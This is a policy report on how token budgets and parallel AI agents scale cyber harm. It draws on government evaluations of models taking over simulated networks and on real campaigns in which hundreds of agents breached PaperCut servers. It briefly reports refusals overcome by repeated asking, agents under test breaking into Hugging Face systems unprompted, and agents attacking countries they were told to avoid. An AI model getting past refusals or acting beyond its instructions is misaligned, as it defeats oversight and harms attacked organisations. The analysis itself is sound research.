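# Inference compute, parallel AI agents and the scale of cyber harm

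## Why might the number of running agents matter as well as the model?

Large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots, can find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them. Companies and government institutes measure this ability by giving a model hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. The score measures what one running copy of the model can do with a fixed amount of computation, but an attacker could run thousands of copies for weeks, against every company that uses a certain product. The harm a model makes possible therefore depends partly on factors the score doesn't measure. A government that wants to reduce the harm could limit the quality of models, the scale at which people run them, or both.

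### Models, tokens, agents and instances

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a model as a computer program, often one that learned from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. It is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters, which the developer fixes during training. Running the finished model is called inference, and inference compute is the computing work this takes. Language models read and write text in tokens. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study of AI and cyber conflict for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts a token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Providers usually charge by the token, which makes tokens a convenient measure of inference compute, but a rough one, because a large model takes more work per token than a small one.

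On its own, a model only turns text into more text. An agent is a model connected to tools, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives memory, a computer interface and web browsers as examples. In a hacking exercise, the software that connects the model to its tools gives it a goal, and the model writes a command. The software runs that command on a real machine and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing its next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times, and each repetition uses tokens. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens an agent may use on one attempt.

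An instance is one running copy of a model or agent. Running a model doesn't use up its file, so an operator can load the same file onto many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). One loaded copy can also serve several agents at once, but memory limits how many, because each stream of text in progress needs its own memory in addition to the model's. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment with self-spreading malicious software in which the researchers loaded one copy of their model onto each of 30 GPUs. The 20 newer GPUs could each handle roughly six requests at once and the 10 older ones roughly three, for a total of about 150. Twice the hardware would have handled about 300.

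The number of instances someone can run therefore depends mostly on how many chips they can buy, rent or steal. An operator with enough chips can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without anyone's permission. With a closed model, the developer or a cloud company holds the parameters and sells access, and can refuse a customer. From here on, deployment scale means how many instances someone runs, for how long, and with how much inference compute in total.

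### Why a cyber weapon has no yield

The damage malicious software does depends on the system it reaches, so engineers cannot rate it before anyone has picked a target, as they can rate a bomb in tons of TNT. *Differentiating Kinetic and Cyber Weapons to Improve Integrated Combat* (Dykstra, Inglis and Walcott, 2020) points out that physical weapons act in a world where gravity and air density hold fairly steady, whereas a small and perhaps unnoticed change to the target's software or settings can spoil a cyber weapon. The security scholar Thomas Rid argued that code carries no explosive charge, so the targeted system has to produce the damage itself (The Register, 2012). For example, Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, contained the configuration of the plant's industrial hardware and infected only controllers that matched (Reinhold and Reuter, 2021).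 It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges there but would have had nothing to sabotage at a factory with different controllers.

There have been attempts to measure the power of cyber weapons. Wavell Room (2018), a British defence site, published a proposed severity scale that would give them "their own Kiloton yield", but its grades describe deaths, economic damage and recovery time, which are consequences of an attack and not properties of the tool. Reinhold and Reuter built their assessment method for export officials, who must judge a tool before anyone uses it, and deliberately left out any score for ranking weapons against each other. Dykstra and colleagues noted in 2020 that the US military had kept effectiveness data on conventional munitions since the 1960s but had no equivalent for cyber weapons. That is now out of date, because the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists a program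 called COLE among its tools for predicting weapon effects. However, *COLE Cyberspace Operations Lethality and Effectiveness*, a flyer from the developer, ARA, describes software that calculates the probability of an effect from the target's properties, including its vulnerabilities, so the result applies to a weapon and a target together.

This dependence on the target also explains why attacks on many targets used to be hard. A single program can spread widely when many machines share a flaw. The Morris worm of 1988 reached around 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, according to Lin's *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*. But most large groups include several types of target, and Lin argues that large-scale impact may well require a different attack for each type. Skilled people did that tailoring, and they are scarce. Withers reports that the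 most sophisticated operations often take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour. Attackers could copy software almost for free, but it could not adapt to different targets, so they still needed skilled people, who cannot be copied.

An agent is somewhere in between because it can adapt to the system it is attacking, and the operator can add another by paying for more computing. If agents adapt well enough, which is uncertain, the number of targets an attacker can take on depends largely on their budget.

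### The harm formula

The idea fits in one line. For a campaign against *n* targets,

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(b_i)\,v_i$$

Here *b* is the number of tokens the operator spends on a target, *p*(*b*) is the chance that the attack succeeds with that many tokens, and *v* is the damage if it does. The subscripts reflect differences between targets in their defences and in what they stand to lose. For a given target, the model determines how quickly *p* rises with tokens and where it levels off, while the operator chooses *b* and *n*. A model's rated capability, its score on tests under a stated budget, amounts to *p* at one value of *b*, averaged over the targets the testers picked, and does not include *n*.

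Risk analysts ordinarily multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a rough calculation with 10 attackers, 200 attacks a year each, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success, which gives about $102 million a year. The formula above differs only in making the chance of success depend on tokens. The chance of success and the number of attacks are then no longer separate inputs, because both draw on the same budget.

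In an invented example, an operator has ten billion tokens to use on attacks. The operator could use 100 million tokens on each of 100 targets. If each attack has a 60% chance of success, the operator should expect 60 successes. The operator could instead use 10 million tokens on each of 1,000 targets. Even if the chance of success per attack falls to 10%, the operator should then expect 100 successes.

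| Tokens per target | Targets | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

When all targets are worth the same, the better campaign is the one with more successes per token, or *p*(*b*) divided by *b*. The wide campaign gets ten successes per billion tokens and the narrow one gets six. If the chance of success at 10 million tokens had been below 6%, the narrow campaign would have been better.

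Unequal targets can reverse the result too. Suppose the best 100 targets are worth five units of damage each and the other 900 are worth one. Concentrating on the best 100 gives an expected harm of 300 units (60 successes at five units each), while spreading over all 1,000 gives 140. So under the formula, attacking more targets does not always cause more harm, and an attacker who wants one particular power station may have no reason to attack others.

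The formula gives the correct average even when successes are correlated, but it doesn't show the spread of possible outcomes. If all 1,000 targets run the same product and the attack depends on one flaw in it, the attack may succeed against nearly all of them or almost none. The formula also adds up damage as though each target were separate. NotPetya, the 2017 malware attack that Withers describes, first hit Ukrainian businesses, then spread around the world and did over $10 billion in damage. For an attack like that, *v* would have to include all the damage downstream of the first victim, which nobody knows beforehand.

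### Three ways to spend more compute

An operator with extra tokens can use them to run each attempt for longer, make repeated attempts on the same target, or attack more targets. Discussions of "more compute" often treat these three uses as one, but their effects are quite different.

An intrusion is a chain of steps, and an attempt that runs out of budget before the last step may achieve nothing. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a simulated network that no tested model could complete on a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, splitting 30 million tokens into three attempts of 10 million would have led to three failures. In other cases, a longer attempt adds very little. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on a machine-learning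 task averaged 52.0 out of 100 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve.

If one attempt on a target succeeds with chance *q*, then *k* independent attempts succeed at least once with chance 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Ten tries at 10% on the same target give about a 65% chance of compromising it, while one try on each of ten such targets compromises one on average. For any *q* and *k*, spreading the attempts compromises at least as many targets on average as repeating them on one. An attacker who does not care which target they compromise therefore never does better by retrying the same one than by trying a new one that is equally weak and equally valuable. Real retries succeed less often than the formula implies, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same place for the same reason.

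Returns also flatten on graded tasks, where the operator keeps the best of many results. Wang and colleagues ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 tasks, one of which was building a browser exploit, and the first 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain from all 100. In their statistical model, the gain from extra attempts grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the gain by about 1.4. Agents did better when they could share notes. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten note-sharing teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents by about 17% on the browser exploit. In each of these experiments, all the agents worked on the same problem.

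A test score doesn't measure the effect of using agents to attack more targets. Each new target adds its own *p* × *v* to the sum, so harm grows in proportion to the number of targets as long as the new ones are as weak and as valuable as the old ones. That condition can't hold forever, but breadth (the number of separate targets in one campaign) doesn't have the built-in diminishing returns that repetition has.

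### A strong claim and a weak one

Two claims go under the slogan that scale matters, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The weak claim is that a rating without a scale is incomplete. AISI already argues the half that concerns *b*, the compute each agent uses. Its researchers treat capability as a curve over compute, and regard any score taken while the curve is still rising as a lower bound. The other half concerns *n*, the number of agents. If a model breaks into 10% of test networks on 10 million tokens, we cannot tell whether to expect one break-in or a hundred without knowing how many copies are running. Given the formula, this claim is hard to dispute. Evaluators cannot know in advance how many copies someone will run, but they could still state what their score would imply at several scales.

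The strong claim is that scale matters more than quality. The formula doesn't settle this, because it multiplies the two. In the wide campaign above, a better model that raised the chance of success from 10% to 20% would double the expected successes, and so would spending another ten billion tokens on a thousand more similar targets. But the chance of success can't exceed 100%, which supports the strong claim. Starting from 10%, a better model can multiply expected successes at that budget by at most ten, while the number of targets can keep rising until money or suitable victims run out.

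Running more agents does not help if each has no chance of success. Only a better model or a weaker defence can change that. The effects of model quality and scale are also hard to separate. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional compute than older ones do, so part of what looks like an effect of scale is due to the model.

There is some direct evidence on whether cheap copies can substitute for a better model, and it is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared teams built from a small model of 27 billion parameters with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger and more expensive model, at equal dollar cost. The teams won on four of eight tasks, which is striking for a small model but still a draw. The study tested several agents working on one problem, so it does not show how a thousand cheap agents would fare against a thousand separate networks, the comparison most needed to support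 the strong claim.

In policy, the weak claim is enough to justify asking how widely a model will run as well as how good it is. Justifying limits on scale instead of quality would require something close to the strong claim.

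## How much more can a model do to one target when given more compute?

In the harm formula, *p*(*b*) is the chance that an attack on one target succeeds when the operator uses *b* tokens on it. Nobody can measure this on real victims, so evaluators estimate it with practice exercises. Until 2026 they mostly tested at one fairly low budget, assuming that more tokens would not change the result much. AISI has since raised the limit several times, and the assumption proved wrong for recent models, though it still holds for weaker models and some kinds of task. This matters for the strong claim because, where the assumption holds, an attacker cannot make up for a poor model by using more tokens.

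### Raising the token limit

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a joint experiment with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models. Each partner ran part of its private test set on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of the agent's loop. The partners concluded that recent models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times the budgets evaluators typically allow.

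Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. The samples were large enough to show that more tokens helped, but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them, such as the tool that condenses an agent's history when it gets too long for the model to read at once.

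A larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), followed in June. It analysed ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden string of text. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. An agent was told when its answer was wrong and could keep trying, much as a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

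The researchers checked whether each curve had levelled off by comparing success at the full budget with success at half of it. They called the remaining growth weak if it was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten curves was that flat, so even the scores at 50 million tokens are lower bounds.

When a model's success rate grows logarithmically with compute, spending more compute per target helps an attacker who wants one particular target but is inefficient for an attacker with many. AISI gave the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget makes a break-in at one particular company six times as likely. But if the targets are interchangeable, an attacker with a billion tokens would do better to make 500 short attempts, with 25 expected successes, than 20 long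 ones, with six.

Irregular's preferred measure of this trade-off is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very low budgets because the agents rarely finish the task. It falls as the budget becomes adequate, then rises again as the extra tokens go to agents that are stuck or have already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks. An attacker with many similar targets would choose roughly the budget with the lowest cost per success, which can be well below the budget at which a model performs best.

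### Human hours and tokens

AISI also reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%. It gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 2.5 million tokens, so the model would succeed on four out of five similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

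When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14, and one recent model's rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Twenty times as many tokens therefore made the horizon six or seven times as long. The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by a bit more than a third.

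The direction of these results is more certain than the 14-hour figure. When AISI described the task set earlier in the year, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so the 14-hour figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Longer tasks need more tokens in a fairly regular way. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its tokens with the time a human needs. The points scatter widely around a power law,

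$$\text{tokens needed} \approx c\,T^{\alpha}$$

where *T* is the human time, *c* is a constant and *α* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Those figures are loose. Taken literally, a thousandfold rise between a minute and an hour would need an exponent of about 1.7.

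The power law helps explain why success rises so steadily with the token budget. A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and each increase lets the model finish a few more of them. A model that fails a long task may therefore only have run out of tokens.

The constant *c* can also fall as models improve, and it seems to be falling already. AISI noted that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. By the rule of thumb, even one hour of human work should take millions of tokens. This suggests that Mythos Preview's horizon at 2.5 million tokens is well above the two hours quoted for the frontier. So if an attack on a network would take a billion tokens today, its defender should not expect that to stay true for long.

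### Why newer models gain more

In March, AISI explained that most models used to waste extra tokens because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches.

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it uses on them. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models were better on all three measures, and their gains in reach and reliability were largest on the hardest tasks. Across the other subjects tested, including mathematics and medicine, reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency.

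Small differences in reliability matter a lot in a long attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that an intrusion takes 32 steps and any failed step ends it. An agent that gets each step right 94% of the time would complete the intrusion only 14% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it 72% of the time. The same difference in reliability hardly shows on short exercises, but big compute budgets are useful mainly on long ones.

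AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

### Attacks on whole networks

A cyber range is a simulated network, and attacking one resembles a real intrusion more than finding a hidden string does. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with a foothold and needs 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No tested model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run and believes performance would keep improving beyond that.

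In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range The Last Ones. The first version AISI tested finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence authority. The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*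 (2026) gives the run counts for the two Astra models.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth) |
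| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the agent a head start. A customer using the public version against a defended company would have a harder task. Even so, within eight months the best models went from sometimes completing an attack on a weakly defended network to completing one on a better defended network every time.

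### When more tokens do nothing

The Zero Energy result is hard to explain by spending. On short exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol is close to its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Yet GPT-6 Astra always completed the Zero Energy range and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Each target seems to have a quality floor, a level of ability below which extra compute does not help a model attack it. GPT-6 Astra is itself below the floor for fully hardened targets, which Irregular found it could not break into.

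Weaker models show the floor more directly, because AISI recorded how far they got as they used more tokens. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5's progress levelled off before the 100 million tokens ran out, and McFadyen and colleagues thought it had probably reached the limit of its ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, reports that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model on these tests, kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32, then stalled, and its remaining tokens did not get it further. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

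The best-documented case is a joint exercise by government institutes in nine jurisdictions, which tested two unnamed models on two public sets of hacking problems (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). On Cybench, the harder set, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed Model E's success rate of around 10%, even though the model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. For both models, the gains from additional tokens had levelled off before 1 million tokens.

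Repetition may explain this. In 29% of Model E's runs, the agent issued exactly the same command at least three times in a row, and Seah and colleagues concluded that it was wasting tokens. Running out of tokens is therefore weak evidence that more tokens would help, and evaluators have to raise the limit to find out whether they do.

The exercise is consistent with AISI's results, because these models behave like the older ones that AISI said had plateaued early. In a July 2026 study, described below, GPT-5.5 solved 94% of Cybench problems at a little over a dollar each. The set-ups differed, but no plausible increase in Model E's budget would have let it match GPT-5.5.

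Refusals can also prevent extra compute from helping. In the same July study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined all 117 Cybench attempts before taking any action, so a larger budget would have changed nothing. Less consistent refusals are a weaker barrier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

An attacker with a model below the floor can wait for a better one. AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A network's floor therefore keeps out attackers who rely on open-weight models only until those models reach it, unless the network's defences improve first.

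### Repeated attempts

It is hard to tell whether a model that fails every attempt cannot break in at all or just has a low chance of success. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts at Zero Energy, as the other two models did, its 12 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. Even at a 5% success rate, a model given fifty attempts would have a 92% chance of breaking in at least once.

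A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts looks nearly harmless in a normal test. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts, and about an 87% chance in a hundred.

Real curves flatten earlier, partly because mistakes are correlated and partly because tasks vary in difficulty. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every task has a 2% chance of success, or that half the tasks have a 4% chance and the other half have none.

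| Attempts per task | Tasks solved if all have a 2% chance | Tasks solved if half have 4% and half have 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

In the second case, no number of attempts can solve more than half the tasks. The two cases look identical after one attempt and almost identical after ten, which is more than most evaluators run. So it is risky to use the formula to predict the results of a thousand attempts from the success rate in a small test. For a mixed set of tasks, the prediction is always too high.

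A mixture can also produce the logarithmic growth that AISI measured. Suppose the tasks' chances of success per attempt are spread evenly across powers of ten, with as many tasks between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. After *k* attempts, an agent will have solved most tasks whose chance is above 1 in *k*. Each doubling of *k* adds about the same number of solved tasks, until only impossible tasks remain.

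In the joint exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in InterCode, the easier of the two problem sets, on some attempts but not on others. The same was true of Model E on 39 tasks. For about half the tasks, success on a single attempt therefore depended partly on luck, and a second attempt could succeed where the first had failed. Model E would have gained from more attempts, even though it gained almost nothing from longer ones.

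### One long run or many short ones

An operator with a fixed number of tokens for one target has to choose between longer runs and more runs. Suppose again that each step of the 32-step intrusion works 94% of the time, but that a failed step does no lasting damage. An agent that stays in the network and retries each failed step needs about 34 step attempts on average to finish, while one that starts again from the beginning after every failure needs about 104. Long runs are better when the task is a chain of steps, progress is kept and the agent can recover from mistakes.

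Short runs are better when the first decision matters most. An agent that has misread the problem may use the rest of its budget on an approach that won't work, while a fresh copy might choose a different one. Short runs also suit tasks that need little work, because a model that can answer in 20,000 tokens gains little from having 10 million.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two options on five sets of tasks, none of them about hacking. For each set, they either gave the largest budget to one attempt or divided it among ten. Ten short attempts did better on average in every set, though the gain varied widely. Success rose from 50% to 78% on medical questions, but only from 67% to 70% on a set of software engineering tasks in which the agent works on a real code base for a long time.

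At smaller budgets, one long attempt often did better than several shorter ones. Dividing the tokens among attempts helped on the medical questions once the budget reached about 23,000 tokens, but on the software tasks only once it reached 23 million or more. Newer models also gained less from starting over, and three of the newest did better on the mathematics problems with one long attempt. Hacking a network is more like the software tasks than the medical questions, so one long attempt probably works better until the budget is large.

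The best length may be somewhere in between. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on problems such as packing shapes tightly, where a solution can always improve a little. They compared the agents' progress with that of independent attempts, which follows an exact rule. If *n* attempts and *m* more are all equally likely to be the best, the odds that the best one is among the *n* are *n* to *m*, whatever the problem. A set with ten times as many attempts as another therefore has ten-to-one odds of containing the best one.

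Early in a run, the agents improved faster than this rule because they were building on their own work. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than it. For one agent on a packing problem, the change came at about 38 million tokens. Based on the ratings Liu and colleagues report, with a total of 100 million tokens, three runs of about 33 million each should beat a single long run about 82% of the time and ten short runs about 89% of the time.

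They tentatively suggest that progress slows because an agent commits to an approach early and finds it harder and harder to leave. Top human contestants on similar problems kept improving without this slowdown over contests of 10 to 14 days. Nobody has repeated the experiment on cyber ranges. If the same pattern holds there, an attacker with a very large budget for one network would do best to split it among a few long runs, each with enough tokens to finish.

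### Attack tasks and defence tasks

If compute helped defenders as much as attackers, more of it on both sides might leave the balance unchanged. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested whether it helps both equally by giving the same models attack and defence tasks. They used 39 Cybench problems for attack and 31 questions for defence, drawn from a public training exercise in which an analyst searches security logs to reconstruct two past incidents. They capped spending at $2.10 per attempt in most runs, then calculated what each model would have scored if stopped at $0.80.

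On the attack problems, the extra money raised the share solved by 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had already solved 91.5% within the lower cap. On the defence questions, the researchers also doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20. It made about 500 more tool calls, and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

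Kassianik and colleagues think the difference comes from how an agent uses extra budget. On attack problems, it can explore for longer and recover from false starts. On the defence questions, it often runs more searches after it has already overlooked the important record. This fits AISI's view that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run an exploit to see whether it works, but a mistaken account of an incident can look as convincing as a correct one.

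The contrast between attack and defence is less clear than the headline numbers suggest. Spending more than $0.80 raised GPT-5.5's defence score by 6.9 points, which was more than it gained on attack. The public exercise is also old enough that models may have learned some answers in training. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 50% or more without access to the logs, which leaves less room for a larger budget to improve their scores. Investigating a past incident is also only one part of defence. Defenders who use agents to find and fix flaws in their own software search in much the same way as attackers, and may well get similar returns. The study is decent evidence that money alone does not make a model a good investigator, but it does not show that compute favours attackers overall.

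### Tokens in place of hackers

The security researcher Sean Heelan gave AI agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and asked them to write working exploits for it in six scenarios with different protections and goals (*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, 18 January 2026). The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with ten runs each and a limit of 30 million tokens per run.

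In Heelan's tests, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour. The hardest scenario needed a higher token limit, and GPT-5.2 solved it with 50 million tokens in just over three hours. As the problems got harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by spending more, and he ran out of budget before the models reached the limit of what they could solve.

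He concluded that we should start planning for a near future in which the limit on a group's ability to write exploits, break into networks and stay there is its "token throughput over time", not the number of hackers it employs. If he is right, deployment scale would largely replace the supply of skilled people as the constraint on attackers.

For writing exploits, the claim has good support. Heelan says an agent can turn tokens into results only if it can search for a solution without human help and check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets both conditions, because an attacker can copy the target program, let agents fail against the copy thousands of times, and use only the version that works. But QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the equivalent part of a major browser, and the exploits relied on known gaps in the protections. Heelan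 said nobody could be sure about harder targets without spending the tokens to find out.

Heelan acknowledged that the claim is much less certain for the rest of an intrusion, and thought his experiment provided little evidence about it. Once an agent is inside someone else's network, a wrong move can alert the defenders, who may remove it and close the way in. Retrying a failed step then risks detection, and a long run has less of an advantage over a fresh start.

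The range results since then have shown that agents can get through a whole network, but AISI's published tests have not included defenders who fight back. Irregular tests evasion, the skill an agent would need against such defenders. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run, scored 52% on evasion, only one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it.

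## What have attackers achieved by running many agents at once?

Cyber ranges test agents against one network at a time, so they help estimate *p*(*b*), but evidence about breadth has to come from real attacks. Two campaigns between August and October 2026 are documented well enough to put rough numbers into the harm formula, and a few others are useful for comparison.

### PaperCut: one flaw on many servers

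PaperCut is a program that schools, companies and other organisations use to track and charge for printing. According to SC Media, its developer issued emergency fixes on 27 August 2026 for two serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later an operator, probably a Russian speaker, set AI agents to work on the same flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers through a network of decoy systems, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

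The operator began on the afternoon of 31 August with an empty workspace. The agents worked out how to exploit the flaws, practised on a small replica of an office network, and compiled a list of possible victims that soon reached 1,005 addresses. They broke into a real server just under four hours after the start, and controlled its whole network a little over two hours later.

The full campaign started the next morning with hundreds of agents, which ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries, at 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify. Nearly half the victims were in education, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are.

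Breaking into a print server lets an attacker run commands on one machine. Full control means having a domain administrator's rights, which cover every account and computer on the network. GreyNoise counted how many of the operator's victims had reached each stage.

| Stage reached | Victims | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|
| Commands run on the print server | 440 | 100% |
| Credentials taken | 280 | 64% |
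| Deeper system or network secrets taken | 147 | 33% |
| Full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

The drop from 440 to 12 could mean that taking over a network is much harder than breaking into a server, or that the operator had not yet pursued the rest. GreyNoise's timings support the second explanation, at least in part. Where the operator gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. The operator did not take over some of the 12 networks until days after the first break-in, but GreyNoise attributes those delays to the operator's inaction.

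The order of events supports the same conclusion. GreyNoise's timeline lists eight cases of full control among the 78 organisations breached in the first hour, or about 10%. The operator took full control of at most four of the remaining 360 or so victims, about 1%. Later victims may have been better defended, but a lack of follow-up seems a likelier explanation for such a large difference. If the first-hour rate had held throughout, the operator would have controlled about 40 networks.

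Difficulty probably explains some of the drop too. On some of the 12 networks, the print software already ran with an administrator's rights, so the first break-in gave the operator nearly everything. Most organisations are presumably more careful. The operator may also have planned to pass the access on to other criminals, and so had little reason to go further. The 3% comes from an unfinished campaign, so it is a poor estimate of how often agents can take over a network once they are inside.

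It is also unclear how much the number of agents mattered. Every server had the same flaw, so one exploit worked on all of them, and a conventional script might have spread it about as widely. The Morris worm reached thousands of machines in 1988 without any AI. The agents' clearest contribution was speed. They started from nothing and had a first victim within an afternoon, and they repaired a bug mid-campaign without help. Speed matters when a fix for the flaw is already out, because more potential victims install it each day.

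More agents did not sustain the campaign's initial pace. After 78 organisations in the first hour, the campaign added roughly ten servers an hour for the rest of the day. The operator ran into performance problems, and the easiest targets may have been running out.

Other campaigns against a single product have reached similar numbers. Earlier in 2026, an AI-driven campaign breached more than 600 devices made by Fortinet, a network security company, according to Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices*.

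The operator had only loose control over the agents. The operator had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but about 20 of the 440 victims were in those countries, and GreyNoise could not explain why. Agents can also attack without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

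### Cairn: 1,200 different websites

The agents in the second campaign had no common flaw to exploit. Cairn is a free platform that coordinates AI agents working on a problem, and its author says it was never meant for hacking. Beginning around 2 October, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen Cairn control panels that hackers had left open to the internet. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes what he saw as the hackers chose targets and directed their agents. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters investigation, gives figures for the most prolific hacker.

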